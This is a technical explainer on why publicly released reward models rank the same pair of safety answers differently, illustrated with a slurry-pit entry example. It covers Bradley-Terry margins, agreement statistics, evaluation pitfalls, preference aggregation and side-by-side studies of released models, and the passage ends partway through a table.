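# Why reward models disagree about the same answers to domain-specific safety questions

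## Reward models, response pairs and how disagreement is measured

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers use the score to train another language model, called the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People supply judgements at the start, and the reward model then replaces them during training because the policy writes more than people could read.

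Publicly released reward models can rank the same two answers in opposite order. This disagreement matters most for domain-specific safety prompts, which are questions whose safe answer depends on specialist knowledge, such as how to enter a slurry pit or what to do after missing a dose of a blood thinner. An answer may be a structured framework, which works through the field's own method in order, with conditions and decision points, or a general checklist, which is a flat list of precautions that would suit many situations. No published study appears to have compared how different reward models score these two forms on such prompts, so the evidence comes from related experiments, and applying it to this case requires some inference.

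### From people's choices to a score

Reward model training starts from preference data, which consists of response pairs (two answers to the same question), each labelled with the answer that a person or a model preferred. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Nvidia collected one such dataset. Annotators saw a question with two answers and either chose one of six verdicts, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or declared both answers invalid. Ties were not allowed, because the team wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team then kept the three closest verdicts on each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where even those were more than two points apart, along with a further 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, which left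 7,118 pairs.

A reward model trained on such data has therefore been trained mainly on pairs on which people agreed. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) applies a similar filter where a reward model supplies the labels, keeping only rankings in which neighbouring answers have well-separated scores. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it also leaves fewer pairs of competent answers on which careful readers disagree. A structured framework paired with a general checklist may often be such a pair.

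To build the reward model, developers take a base model (an existing language model), remove the output layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that turns the final internal state into one number. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, set out, they fit that number to the labels with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. With $r(y)$ for the score of answer $y$:

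$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The margin is the difference $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$. A margin of 0 gives a 50% probability that $y_1$ is preferred, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. For every labelled pair, the training algorithm computes the loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The loss is about 0.05 at $m = 3$ and about 3.05 at $m = -3$, where the model scores the other answer higher.

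Training fixes the differences between scores for the same question, but not their overall level. Adding 100 to every score would change neither the margins nor the loss. The added constant could even differ from question to question, because the formula only compares answers to the same question.

### Types of reward model

The design just described gives a single-score model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight of these, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million response pairs, using only the Bradley–Terry objective. In a variant that doesn't use pairs, annotators rate each answer by itself and the model learns to predict the rating by minimizing squared error. One model that Wang and colleagues trained this way predicts helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, so its scores do have a fixed level, set by the rating scale.

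ArmoRM is the best-known multi-score model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it to predict 19 ratings for each answer, among them helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and to combine them into one score:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(\text{question}) \cdot r'_i(\text{question, answer})$$

The weights $g_i$ are non-negative, sum to 1, and come from a small gating network whose only input is the question. The designers wanted safety to have a large weight on prompts that easily draw an unsafe answer and a small weight on a maths problem. The term $r'_i$ is a rating corrected for verbosity. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the model subtracts a share of the verbosity rating from each. The weights are the same for both answers in a response pair but can change with the question. It is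 not obvious how much weight safety would get on a practical question about a farm pump, which has none of the wording of a harmful request.

Surveys tend to group these designs together. For example, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses ArmoRM among the "discriminative" models, which have a numerical output layer.

Generative reward models produce text instead. The model in *GRAM* (2025) reads the question with both answers and predicts a label for the better one. To score a single answer, it compares that answer with a reference answer and produces a score between 0 and 1. Other generative models write out an assessment before the verdict. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts it as the most common generative reward model, while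 *RightDiff* (2026) puts it in a separate family because it has not been trained for the task. The separation is useful here because changing the judge's prompt can change its verdict without retraining.

### Two kinds of safety question

In this literature, "safety" covers two problems. The first is whether a model should answer at all, for instance when someone asks how to make a weapon. The second, which includes the slurry pit example, is which of two permissible answers better protects the person when the model clearly should answer.

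The safety sections of the two RewardBench benchmarks, which are standard tests of reward models, measure whether a model correctly favours refusing or responding. The original, from Lambert and colleagues, has 740 safety response pairs in five subsets. The right choice is the refusal in 490 pairs, and in the other 250 it is the response to a harmless question that contains an alarming word. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 new safety prompts to test the same thing. The top model in its ranking, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, scores 96.7% on that section. A farmer's adviser could learn almost nothing from that score about which of two permissible answers the model would rank first.

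The "Ties" section of RewardBench 2 comes closer. It has 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The same Skywork model scores 81.2 on this section. But the section assumes that the correct answers are equally good, and two permissible answers about a slurry pit can differ in whether the farmer survives.

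### The slurry-pit example

A farmer asks how to enter a slurry pit to free a pump. Slurry is liquid manure, which gives off gases including hydrogen sulphide. At high concentrations, hydrogen sulphide deadens the sense of smell, so people can't rely on smell to detect it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, names toxic gas as the most common hazard when people repair or clean such pits.

One answer is a structured framework:

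1. Isolate the machinery. Shut off and lock out the pump and the agitator so that nothing can start.
2. Ventilate the pit before entry and throughout.
3. Test the air for oxygen and for toxic and explosive gases, and keep testing.
4. Do not enter unless you have breathing apparatus with its own air supply, the training to use it, a harness and a lifeline. If any of these is missing, call a specialist contractor.
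5. Post a trained observer outside who can call for help, and rehearse the rescue beforehand.

The other answer is a general checklist that recommends wearing gloves and boots, keeping a first-aid kit close by, telling someone where you are going, taking a phone and watching your footing. The advice is correct, but it does not mention gas and would apply equally well to clearing a gutter.

The framework follows published procedures. A poster from the Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health (2025) allows entry only once the earlier steps are complete and a trained observer stands outside. A second poster from the center (2025) gives 19.5% as the lower limit for oxygen. The Extension Foundation's *Confined Spaces* adds at least 15 minutes of ventilation and a winch on a tripod to lift out anyone who collapses. The requirement for breathing apparatus comes from HSE, the British regulator,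 which rules out entry without it. Its Northern Irish counterpart, HSENI, warns that a facemask will not help and that a gas monitor is only a back-up.

The term "structured framework" describes how an answer is organized, so an answer can fit the term and still be unsafe. If step 4 left out the breathing apparatus, the answer would still be orderly but would lack the condition that HSE insists on. The posters call for an entry permit or checklist, meaning a form that covers that pit's critical hazards, and an answer built around such a form would count as a structured framework. A scoring rubric, the written criteria a grader uses to score an answer, is different from both.

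### Reading the scores

Suppose that three reward models score the two answers as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Reward model | Framework | Checklist | Margin (framework minus checklist) | Probability that the framework wins, from the raw margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 2.6 | +1.5 | 82% |
| B | 11.0 | 12.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| C | 0.31 | 0.30 | +0.01 | 50% |

Model A gives the framework 4.1 and ranks it first, while model B gives it 11.0 but ranks it second. Scores can't be compared across models, so we compare the margins between answers within each model, and these show that A and B disagree. Model C ranks the answers as A does, by a hundredth of a point. That looks like a near-tie, meaning a margin small compared with that reward model's usual margins, but we would need to know C's usual margins to be sure.

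The scale of the margins differs greatly between real models. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, ran two released models on about 695 RewardBench pairs each. The average size of the margin in an older single-score Skywork model ranged from 4.5 on correctness pairs to 9.4 on safety pairs. In ArmoRM it ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 on the same categories. If C worked on the Skywork scale, a margin of 0.01 would be less than a four-hundredth of the average and could be ignored. On the ArmoRM scale it would be a tenth of the average safety margin but half the average correctness margin, which is not negligible.

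The last column of the table would also be misleading for a model like ArmoRM. Its training multiplies the score difference by a scaling factor before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developers started that factor at 100. At that value, C's margin of 0.01 becomes 1, and the probability that the framework wins rises from 50% to 73%.

These averages are an imperfect baseline because RewardBench pairs mostly have one clearly better answer, so margins between two permissible answers will probably be smaller. It would be fairer to compare C's margin with its margins on many other pairs of permissible answers. The same applies to A and B, because their equal margins of 1.5 can reflect preferences of different strength. If A's margins are usually about 6 and B's about 1, A has a weak preference for the framework and B has a strong preference for the checklist. A comparison between models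 should use the sign of the margin, or the margin divided by the model's typical spread.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of response pairs on which two reward models prefer opposite answers. For example, suppose two models judge 100 slurry-type pairs, each containing a framework and a checklist. The first prefers the framework in 60 pairs and the second in 70. Both prefer the framework in 50 pairs and the checklist in 20, so they agree on 70 pairs and the disagreement rate is 30%.

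Some of that agreement would come about by luck, since both models lean towards frameworks anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the standard formula, with $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the two models chose independently, each at its own rate, both would pick the framework in 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 of cases and both would pick the checklist in 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Chance agreement is then 0.54, and

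$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} = \frac{0.16}{0.46} \approx 0.35$$

The models agree on 70% of the 100 pairs, which is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one label dominates. If two graders each approve 95% of items and agree on 92%, kappa is only about 0.16, because they would agree on 90.5% by chance. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that LLM judges agreed on whether research plans raised ethical issues in more than 90% of cases, yet kappa was below 0.25 because nearly all the plans raised none. *SpecEval* reports the same effect with human raters. So if every reward model preferred the framework almost every time, a low kappa between them would not mean that they often disagreed. Kappa is best read alongside the raw agreement rate and the number of times each model chose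 each form.

Weighted kappa counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one, which suits verdicts given on a scale. On the raw Nvidia preference data, weighted kappa between the human annotators was 0.489. It reached 0.878 only after the team removed outlying verdicts and pairs without a clear winner.

To compare how two reward models rank more than two answers to one question, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of answers, subtracts the number that the models order oppositely from the number they order alike, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Ten answers make 45 pairs. If two models order 35 alike and 10 oppositely, tau is 25/45, or about 0.56. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.55 means that the models order about 78% of pairs alike. Readers of side-by-side tests of released reward models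 can easily mistake this for 55% agreement. Tau also gives a reversed pair the same weight whether the two answers are nearly tied or are the best and the worst.

When scores are tied, a variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator to account for the ties. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses tau-b for eight language models whose scores could take only eleven values, so ties are bound to be common.

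### Disagreement that comes from the scoring set-up

Two reward models can also appear to disagree because someone ran one of them incorrectly. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who scored the same dataset with the same reward model three times, changing only the batch size (the number of examples processed at once). Agreement with the dataset's labels was 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%.

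The chat template, the formatting that marks where a question ends and an answer begins, caused part of the problem. A reward model learns to score text in one format, and the user had supplied another. With the right template, and two fixes to the way the software cut and padded the text, the results stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% across four batch sizes. The average score for preferred answers was about 3.6 with the correct template and 2.7 with the wrong one. In another case, involving an older type of model called DeBERTa, a fault in batch processing gave five identical copies of a text scores that ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. Software can also cut off the end of a long answer, along with the marker where the model should read out its score, which is a particular risk when a long framework is compared with a short checklist.

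Even when everything is set up correctly, Interconnects puts the unavoidable error at 1–3% on most accuracy results. The post suggests that models with small margins suffer more, but its figures do not show this clearly, as two models with average margins of 2.64 and 0.82 both moved by about one percentage point across batch sizes. For a single response pair, though, noise can reverse the ranking only if it exceeds the margin.

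Numerical precision is one source of such noise. Researchers often run reward models in 16-bit formats to save memory, as Nadaf did with both of his. He used bfloat16, which represents numbers between 8 and 16 only in steps of 1/16. On a model with scores like B's, two answers with unrounded scores of 11.01 and 11.03 would both be rounded to 11.0. Near 0.3 the steps are about 0.002, so rounding the final score would not erase C's margin of 0.01, though rounding errors inside the network could add up to more than that.

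Exact ties distort the counts. Under the RewardBench rule that Lambert and colleagues describe, the designated answer wins only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie counts against it. If a script applied this rule with the framework as the designated answer, it would record a preference for the checklist even when the reward model scored the two equally. Counting ties separately avoids this error, and rescoring the closest pairs in 32-bit precision shows which of the remaining disagreements persist.

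## Theory: why models trained on the same preferences can rank a new pair differently

When two reward models are run correctly but still rank the slurry-pit answers in opposite order, the disagreement comes from how training turned comparisons into scores. The training pairs may not determine whether a framework ranks above a checklist. Or they may determine it, but the result depends on who labelled the pairs and which other answers the labellers saw.

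### What comparisons fix

Training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so one model can score both slurry-pit answers around 3 and another can score both around 12. This difference in level can't explain why the models prefer different answers. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding an amount that depends only on the question to both scores doesn't change the margin between them.

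The labels also indicate how large a margin should be, if people are inconsistent in the way the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. If 88% of people choose the framework, the best-fitting margin is 2, since sigmoid(2) is about 0.88. If everyone chooses it, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that unlimited noisy choices reveal differences in reward, while noiseless choices reveal little more than the order. Discarding pairs without a clear winner, as Nvidia does, pushes a dataset towards the noiseless case, where the size of the margins probably depends a good deal on when training stops.

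Enough labels on a particular pair would settle its order, but a new pair has no labels in the training set. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward can take any value on events that cannot occur in the training environment. They add that if the situations in training and use barely overlap, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

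### Two features that rise together

In Zhao's medical example, a rater prefers a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how they would compare two longer answers.

A reward with only two features is enough to turn this ambiguity into a reversal. Let specificity measure how closely an answer follows the procedure for the hazard in question, let breadth measure how many kinds of precaution it covers, and let

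$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{specificity} + w_2 \cdot \text{breadth}.$$

Suppose that in every training pair one answer is one unit higher on both features, and that raters choose it 88% of the time. The margin is $w_1 + w_2$ on every pair, so the best fit requires only that $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. More pairs of the same kind would not determine the individual weights.

If the framework in a new pair is one unit higher on specificity and one unit lower on breadth, the pair's margin is $w_1 - w_2$, which the training data never constrained.

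| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Margin on training pairs | Margin on the new pair | Probability that the framework wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +2 | +2 | 88% |
| (1, 1) | +2 | 0 | 50% |
| (0, 2) | +2 | −2 | 12% |

All three models have the same training loss, and they would score identically on a held-out test set made of similar pairs.

In this example, the initial weights determine which final weights the model reaches. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the loss, changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by equal amounts because the features differ equally in every pair. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. A model that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (1.2, 0.8) and gives the framework a margin of +0.4, the same as its initial difference.

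The base model can matter even if both weights start at zero. Suppose one base model doubles the specificity value it passes to the final layer and leaves the breadth value unchanged. Each training step then moves the weight on specificity twice as far as the weight on breadth. Training stops with those weights at 0.8 and 0.4, which is equivalent to $w_1 = 1.6$ and $w_2 = 0.4$ in the original formula and gives a margin of +1.2 on the new pair. A base model that doubles breadth instead gives a margin of −1.2. Experiments that vary the base model and the random seed can show whether anything like this happens in full-size networks.

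*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2023) bounds the error in the fitted weights of a reward that is linear in any number of features. The bound counts error in each direction according to how much the training pairs varied in that direction. The pairs above never vary in the direction "more specific but narrower", so only a small stabilizing term in the bound limits error in that direction.

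Real training pairs plausibly have this shape, because a good answer tends to be both more specific and broader than a careless one. Zhao warns that if the rejected answers are all obviously bad, a model may learn only coarse preferences from the data. Filters that keep the pairs on which raters agree will probably make contrasts between good and careless answers more common.

A few pairs that separate the two features may not be enough to make two models agree. Suppose 60% of raters would choose the specific but narrower answer in such pairs, and two developers each collect five independent labels on them, along with thousands of ordinary pairs. In the two-feature model, the sign of $w_1 - w_2$ follows the majority of those five labels, regardless of the total size of the dataset. Each majority has a 32% chance of favoring the other answer, so the two trained models have a 43% chance of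 disagreeing. With 101 such labels each, that chance would fall to about 4%.

So far neither set of weights is wrong. But breadth might be a mere by-product of good answers, in which case rewarding it is a mistake. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the term "reward confusion" for the failure of limited preference data to separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as

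$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha) s,$$

where $q$ is the answer's real acceptability, $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Say the framework has $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.3$, and the checklist has $q = 0.6$ and $s = 0.8$. The framework's margin is then $0.8\alpha - 0.5$. A model with $\alpha = 0.8$ prefers the framework by 0.14, and a model with $\alpha = 0.4$ prefers the checklist by 0.18. If $q$ and $s$ rose together in the training pairs, both models would have looked accurate there. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes scoring rubrics as an attempt to reduce this freedom, because they score each desired property separately.

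### Pooled labels

Even if the data settled every margin, two models could disagree because different people labelled their data. Imagine that specialists always choose the framework and lay raters always choose the checklist. (How far real raters divide along these lines is a matter for rating studies.) If specialists supply a share $p$ of the labels on a pair, the average loss at margin $m$ is

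$$p \log(1 + e^{-m}) + (1 - p)\log(1 + e^{m}),$$

which is smallest where $\text{sigmoid}(m) = p$, that is, at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With 70% specialists the margin is about +0.85. With 30% it is about −0.85. Each model predicts the choices of its own raters perfectly, and collecting more labels from the same mix would only bring each closer to its own figure.

The margin does not show that the raters were divided, because a single group who each picked the framework 70% of the time would also produce +0.85. A small margin can therefore result from two groups with firm and opposite views, so it does not necessarily mean that the two answers are about equally good.

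Developers can also change the margin by how they prepare the labels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many prominent systems reduce several people's labels to a majority vote before training. If three raters from the 70/30 pool vote each time, the framework wins 78% of the majority votes and the margin rises to about 1.29. With a very large panel, the framework would win every time, and the data would not reflect the lay raters' preferences at all.

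### Hidden context and the Borda count

A mix of raters creates what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is any information that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity and, if a dataset combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the criterion the rater applied. The model outputs one score per answer, so it has to combine the contexts somehow.

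Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training combines raters' differing preferences using the Borda count voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer from the pool. The training loss is lowest when, for each answer, the model's predicted win rates against the other answers have the same total as the observed ones. An answer with a higher total must have a higher score, so the scores rank answers by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model free to give each answer any score.

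With only two answers, the ranking depends on which one most raters prefer. With more, whether the framework ranks above the checklist can depend on the other answers in the pool. Suppose that 70% of raters are specialists, the rest are lay raters, and the pool also includes a vague answer ("be careful, and ask someone if unsure"). The specialists rank the framework first, the checklist second and the vague answer last. The lay raters find the framework hard to follow, so they rank the checklist first, the vague answer second and the framework last. Now suppose the pool also includes a paraphrase of the vague answer, which both groups rank just below the original.

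| Average win rate against the others | Framework | Checklist | Vague answer | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers in the pool | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 | – |
| Four answers in the pool | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The trained model ranks the framework first among three answers, but adding the paraphrase as a fourth makes it rank the checklist first, although the raters are the same and 70% of them still prefer the framework to the checklist. This happens because the checklist is always preferred to the paraphrase, while the framework is preferred to the paraphrase only 70% of the time. Two developers could hire identical raters and still train models with opposite rankings, only because one had sampled more weak answers.

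Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a natural risk with language models, which produce many rewordings of the same answer. They also report a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it rewards broad acceptability over strong support and can favour bland options over distinctive ones. A general checklist that nobody objects to is likely to rank high under such a rule.

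Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove when the learned reward follows one group's ordering completely. If that group disagrees with others about two answers that are next to each other in its own ranking, a share above $(n-1)/n$ is enough, where $n$ is the number of answers. The threshold is 67% for three answers and 75% for four, so a 70% share of specialists is enough in the first row of the table but not in the second. They also prove that if every rater prefers the safe option to the unsafe one, the learned reward ranks that pair correctly, whatever else the raters disagree about. Both results fit their tests on simulated control tasks, in which one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward put safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, and it over-rewarded what the majority liked. For the slurry pit, the second result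 requires lay raters to recognize that an answer that doesn't mention gas is dangerous, which they may not know.

Real datasets lack the even spread of comparisons that the Borda theorem assumes. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated a design that mostly compared items of similar strength. Borda-type scores then mainly reflected how an item did against those similar items. Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings, did best when the simulated raters followed its assumptions. When they didn't, its error was 2.3 to 62.1 times that of the paper's own method.

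### A minority that feels strongly

Each preference counts the same in training, however strongly the person holds it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but seriously harms students who need the money.

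The same arithmetic applies to the slurry pit. Suppose 20% of raters are specialists who value the framework 10 points above the checklist because they know the gas can kill, and the other 80% value the checklist 1 point above the framework because it is easier to read. The framework's average score is then higher by $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, but the Bradley–Terry margin is $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.39, which favours the checklist. The margin depends only on the share of raters who prefer each answer, so it would be the same if the specialists valued the framework a thousand points higher.

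A model trained on ratings could rank this pair in the opposite order from a model trained on pairwise choices, even with the same raters and ample data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting ratings by squared error converges on the average rating, which here puts the framework 1.2 points ahead. That lead depends on the rating scale being wide enough to record strong preferences. On a scale from 0 to 4, the specialists could rate the two answers at most 4 points apart, and the averages would be equal.

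No algorithm can recover the average from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In the first, half of the people value answer B 3 points above answer A and half value it 1 point below. In the second, half value B 1 point above A and half value it 3 points below. The average favours B in the first population and A in the second, yet both produce labels split 50–50. Comparisons do recover the order of the averages if the variation caused by hidden context is independent for each answer and has the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for all of them. That seems unlikely for a framework and a checklist, because specialist knowledge should change a reader's opinion of the framework much more. It is also not obvious that a developer should always want the average, since it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme views, which Siththaranjan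 and colleagues point out could also be dangerous.

Their experiment shows that hidden context affects actual reward models. They trained several from one base model, Llama-2-7B, on a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The criterion could initially be inferred from the question, because most harmlessness questions were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then scored 187 pairs of a safe answer and a harmful one to prompts designed to get around safety training. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. The two single-criterion models must therefore have ranked nearly half of the pairs in opposite order. These pairs test whether to answer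 at all, so the figure does not apply to two permissible answers about a farm pump.

The team also trained a version that outputs a mean and a variance for each answer. The visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the combined set. A drop like this could warn a developer that a dataset mixes criteria or groups of raters, even if nobody recorded who gave each label.

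### Telling the causes apart

None of this shows how often each cause operates in real reward models. The feature values and rater shares above are invented, and the theorems describe idealized training. A real reward model is trained on each pair at most a few times. It also uses one set of weights for every question, so a preference it learned from feedback on essays can affect how it scores advice about a slurry pit. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume unlimited data and that people's choices rarely follow the formulas.

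Experiments can distinguish these causes. If the preference data don't determine how a new pair should be ranked, retraining on the same labels with another base model or random seed should sometimes reverse the ranking. If the mix of raters is responsible, labels from a different mix should reverse the ranking even when the base model and seed stay fixed. If the answer pool is responsible, adding or removing paraphrases should affect the ranking when nothing else changes. Released reward models usually differ in several of these respects, so a disagreement between two of them doesn't by itself show which cause is responsible.

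## Side-by-side tests of released reward models

Several research groups have given identical items to reward models that anyone can download, and their tests show how far real models diverge.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment that a language model treats as one unit. The models came from two families of base model, Google's Gemma 2, with about 256,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3, with about 128,000. Nine of the ten were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters.

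Two models from the same developer differed at both ends of the ranking. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one built on Llama put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. At the bottom, the Gemma model had mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model had mostly fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The paper suggests that the bottom of each ranking reflects training for harmlessness in the Gemma model and for helpfulness in the Llama model. A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that the developer trained both models on the same preference data, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

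The 2025 study compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors see two entries (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The ten models scored 7,350 of these entries as answers to a similar question. The average Kendall's tau was 0.55 between two models (about 78% of entry pairs in the same order) and 0.29 between a model and the website's users (about 65%). Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, ArmoRM ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first, and another model ranked "Sports bra" first.

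The lower figure for people is an imperfect measure of error because the website's users were volunteers who saw pictures, answered a slightly different question, and may not be typical of other people. A comparison within the data is more informative for safety. The models' rankings matched people's less closely for bad things than for good ones, with an average tau of 0.08 among the 100 entries people ranked lowest and 0.19 among the 100 they ranked highest.

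Christian and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for the best thing ever, reward models' scores varied more with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. On average, the pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. They connect this to how developers collect preferences. Raters normally choose the better of two answers, so a reward model may learn fine distinctions among good answers and coarse ones among bad answers. The study did not test this explanation by training models on labels that mark the worse answer.

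Common words also tended to score higher. This held for all ten models when the question asked for the best thing and for seven when it asked for the worst. After the team controlled for sentiment, it held for two models on the "best" question and eight on the "worst" question. A slurry-pit framework that mentions hydrogen sulphide and lockout uses rarer words than a checklist about gloves and boots, so this bias could favour the checklist, but only if it persists in a full answer, where hundreds of other words affect the score.

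Developers train reward models on whole answers, so one-word answers are unusual inputs. A single word also can't omit a step or put two steps in the wrong order. The team searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens too, but many were ungrammatical strings that no competent policy would write. The tau of 0.55 shows that models with good scores on the same leaderboard can still disagree a lot, but it doesn't estimate how often they would disagree about safety advice.

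### How much the base model explains

The follow-up paper reports that the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how similarly the models ranked tokens. To get this kind of figure, the 2025 study computed the similarity of every pair of models and tested how well sharing a base model predicted it. The study did the same for developer, parameter count and closeness in RewardBench rank, and each was a significant predictor by itself.

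Base model, size and RewardBench rank largely vary together in this sample of ten reward models. The three models with 27 billion parameters were all built on Gemma and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on RewardBench. The six Llama models had 3 or 8 billion parameters and ranked between 10th and 20th. Any of these three factors could therefore explain the similarity between two large Gemma models.

When the study put all four factors into one regression, closeness in RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all of the explained variance, and the base model was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. A stepwise procedure, which adds and removes factors to find the best-fitting combination, kept the base model, but with a coefficient of 0.05 compared with 0.69 for rank. The 27% figure comes from considering the base model alone, so it includes whatever the base model shares with size and rank. It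 can't be read as the share of disagreement that would disappear if every developer used the same base.

The follow-up gives better evidence of a difference between the families. It tested the same ten models on 54 versions of the question, using word lists that psychologists had compiled for particular values. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships and care higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the preferences for achievement and relationship words reversed, as one would expect if the models were responding to meaning. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between group averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

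The study does not support predicting that a Gemma-based model would favour a warm, reassuring checklist, because a preference for the word "friends" does not necessarily imply a preference for advice to take a friend along. Comparing released models could not establish whether the base model causes the difference, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own models to test this.

### Searching for the largest disagreements

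Full answers are harder to study because there are too many to score them all. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search a large pool for the answers on which two reward models differ most, then ask a judge to settle those cases.

The team drew 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six existing benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and everyday instructions. A language model first rewrote the prompts so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them in training. Five language models, sampled from a set of 20, answered each prompt. The five answers to each prompt form ten pairs, for a total of 10,000.

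Ten reward models then scored every answer. To put their scores on a common scale, the team set each model's lowest score in the dataset to 0 and its highest to 1. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the rescaled scores of two reward models, the discrepancy on a response pair is

$$D = \big|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\big|,$$

which is the distance between the two models' margins. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, the method keeps the ten response pairs with the largest $D$, for a total of 450.

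A large $D$ doesn't always mean that the models prefer different answers, as three invented pairs show.

| Response pair | Margin of model A | Margin of model B | D | Do the models prefer opposite answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 | Yes |
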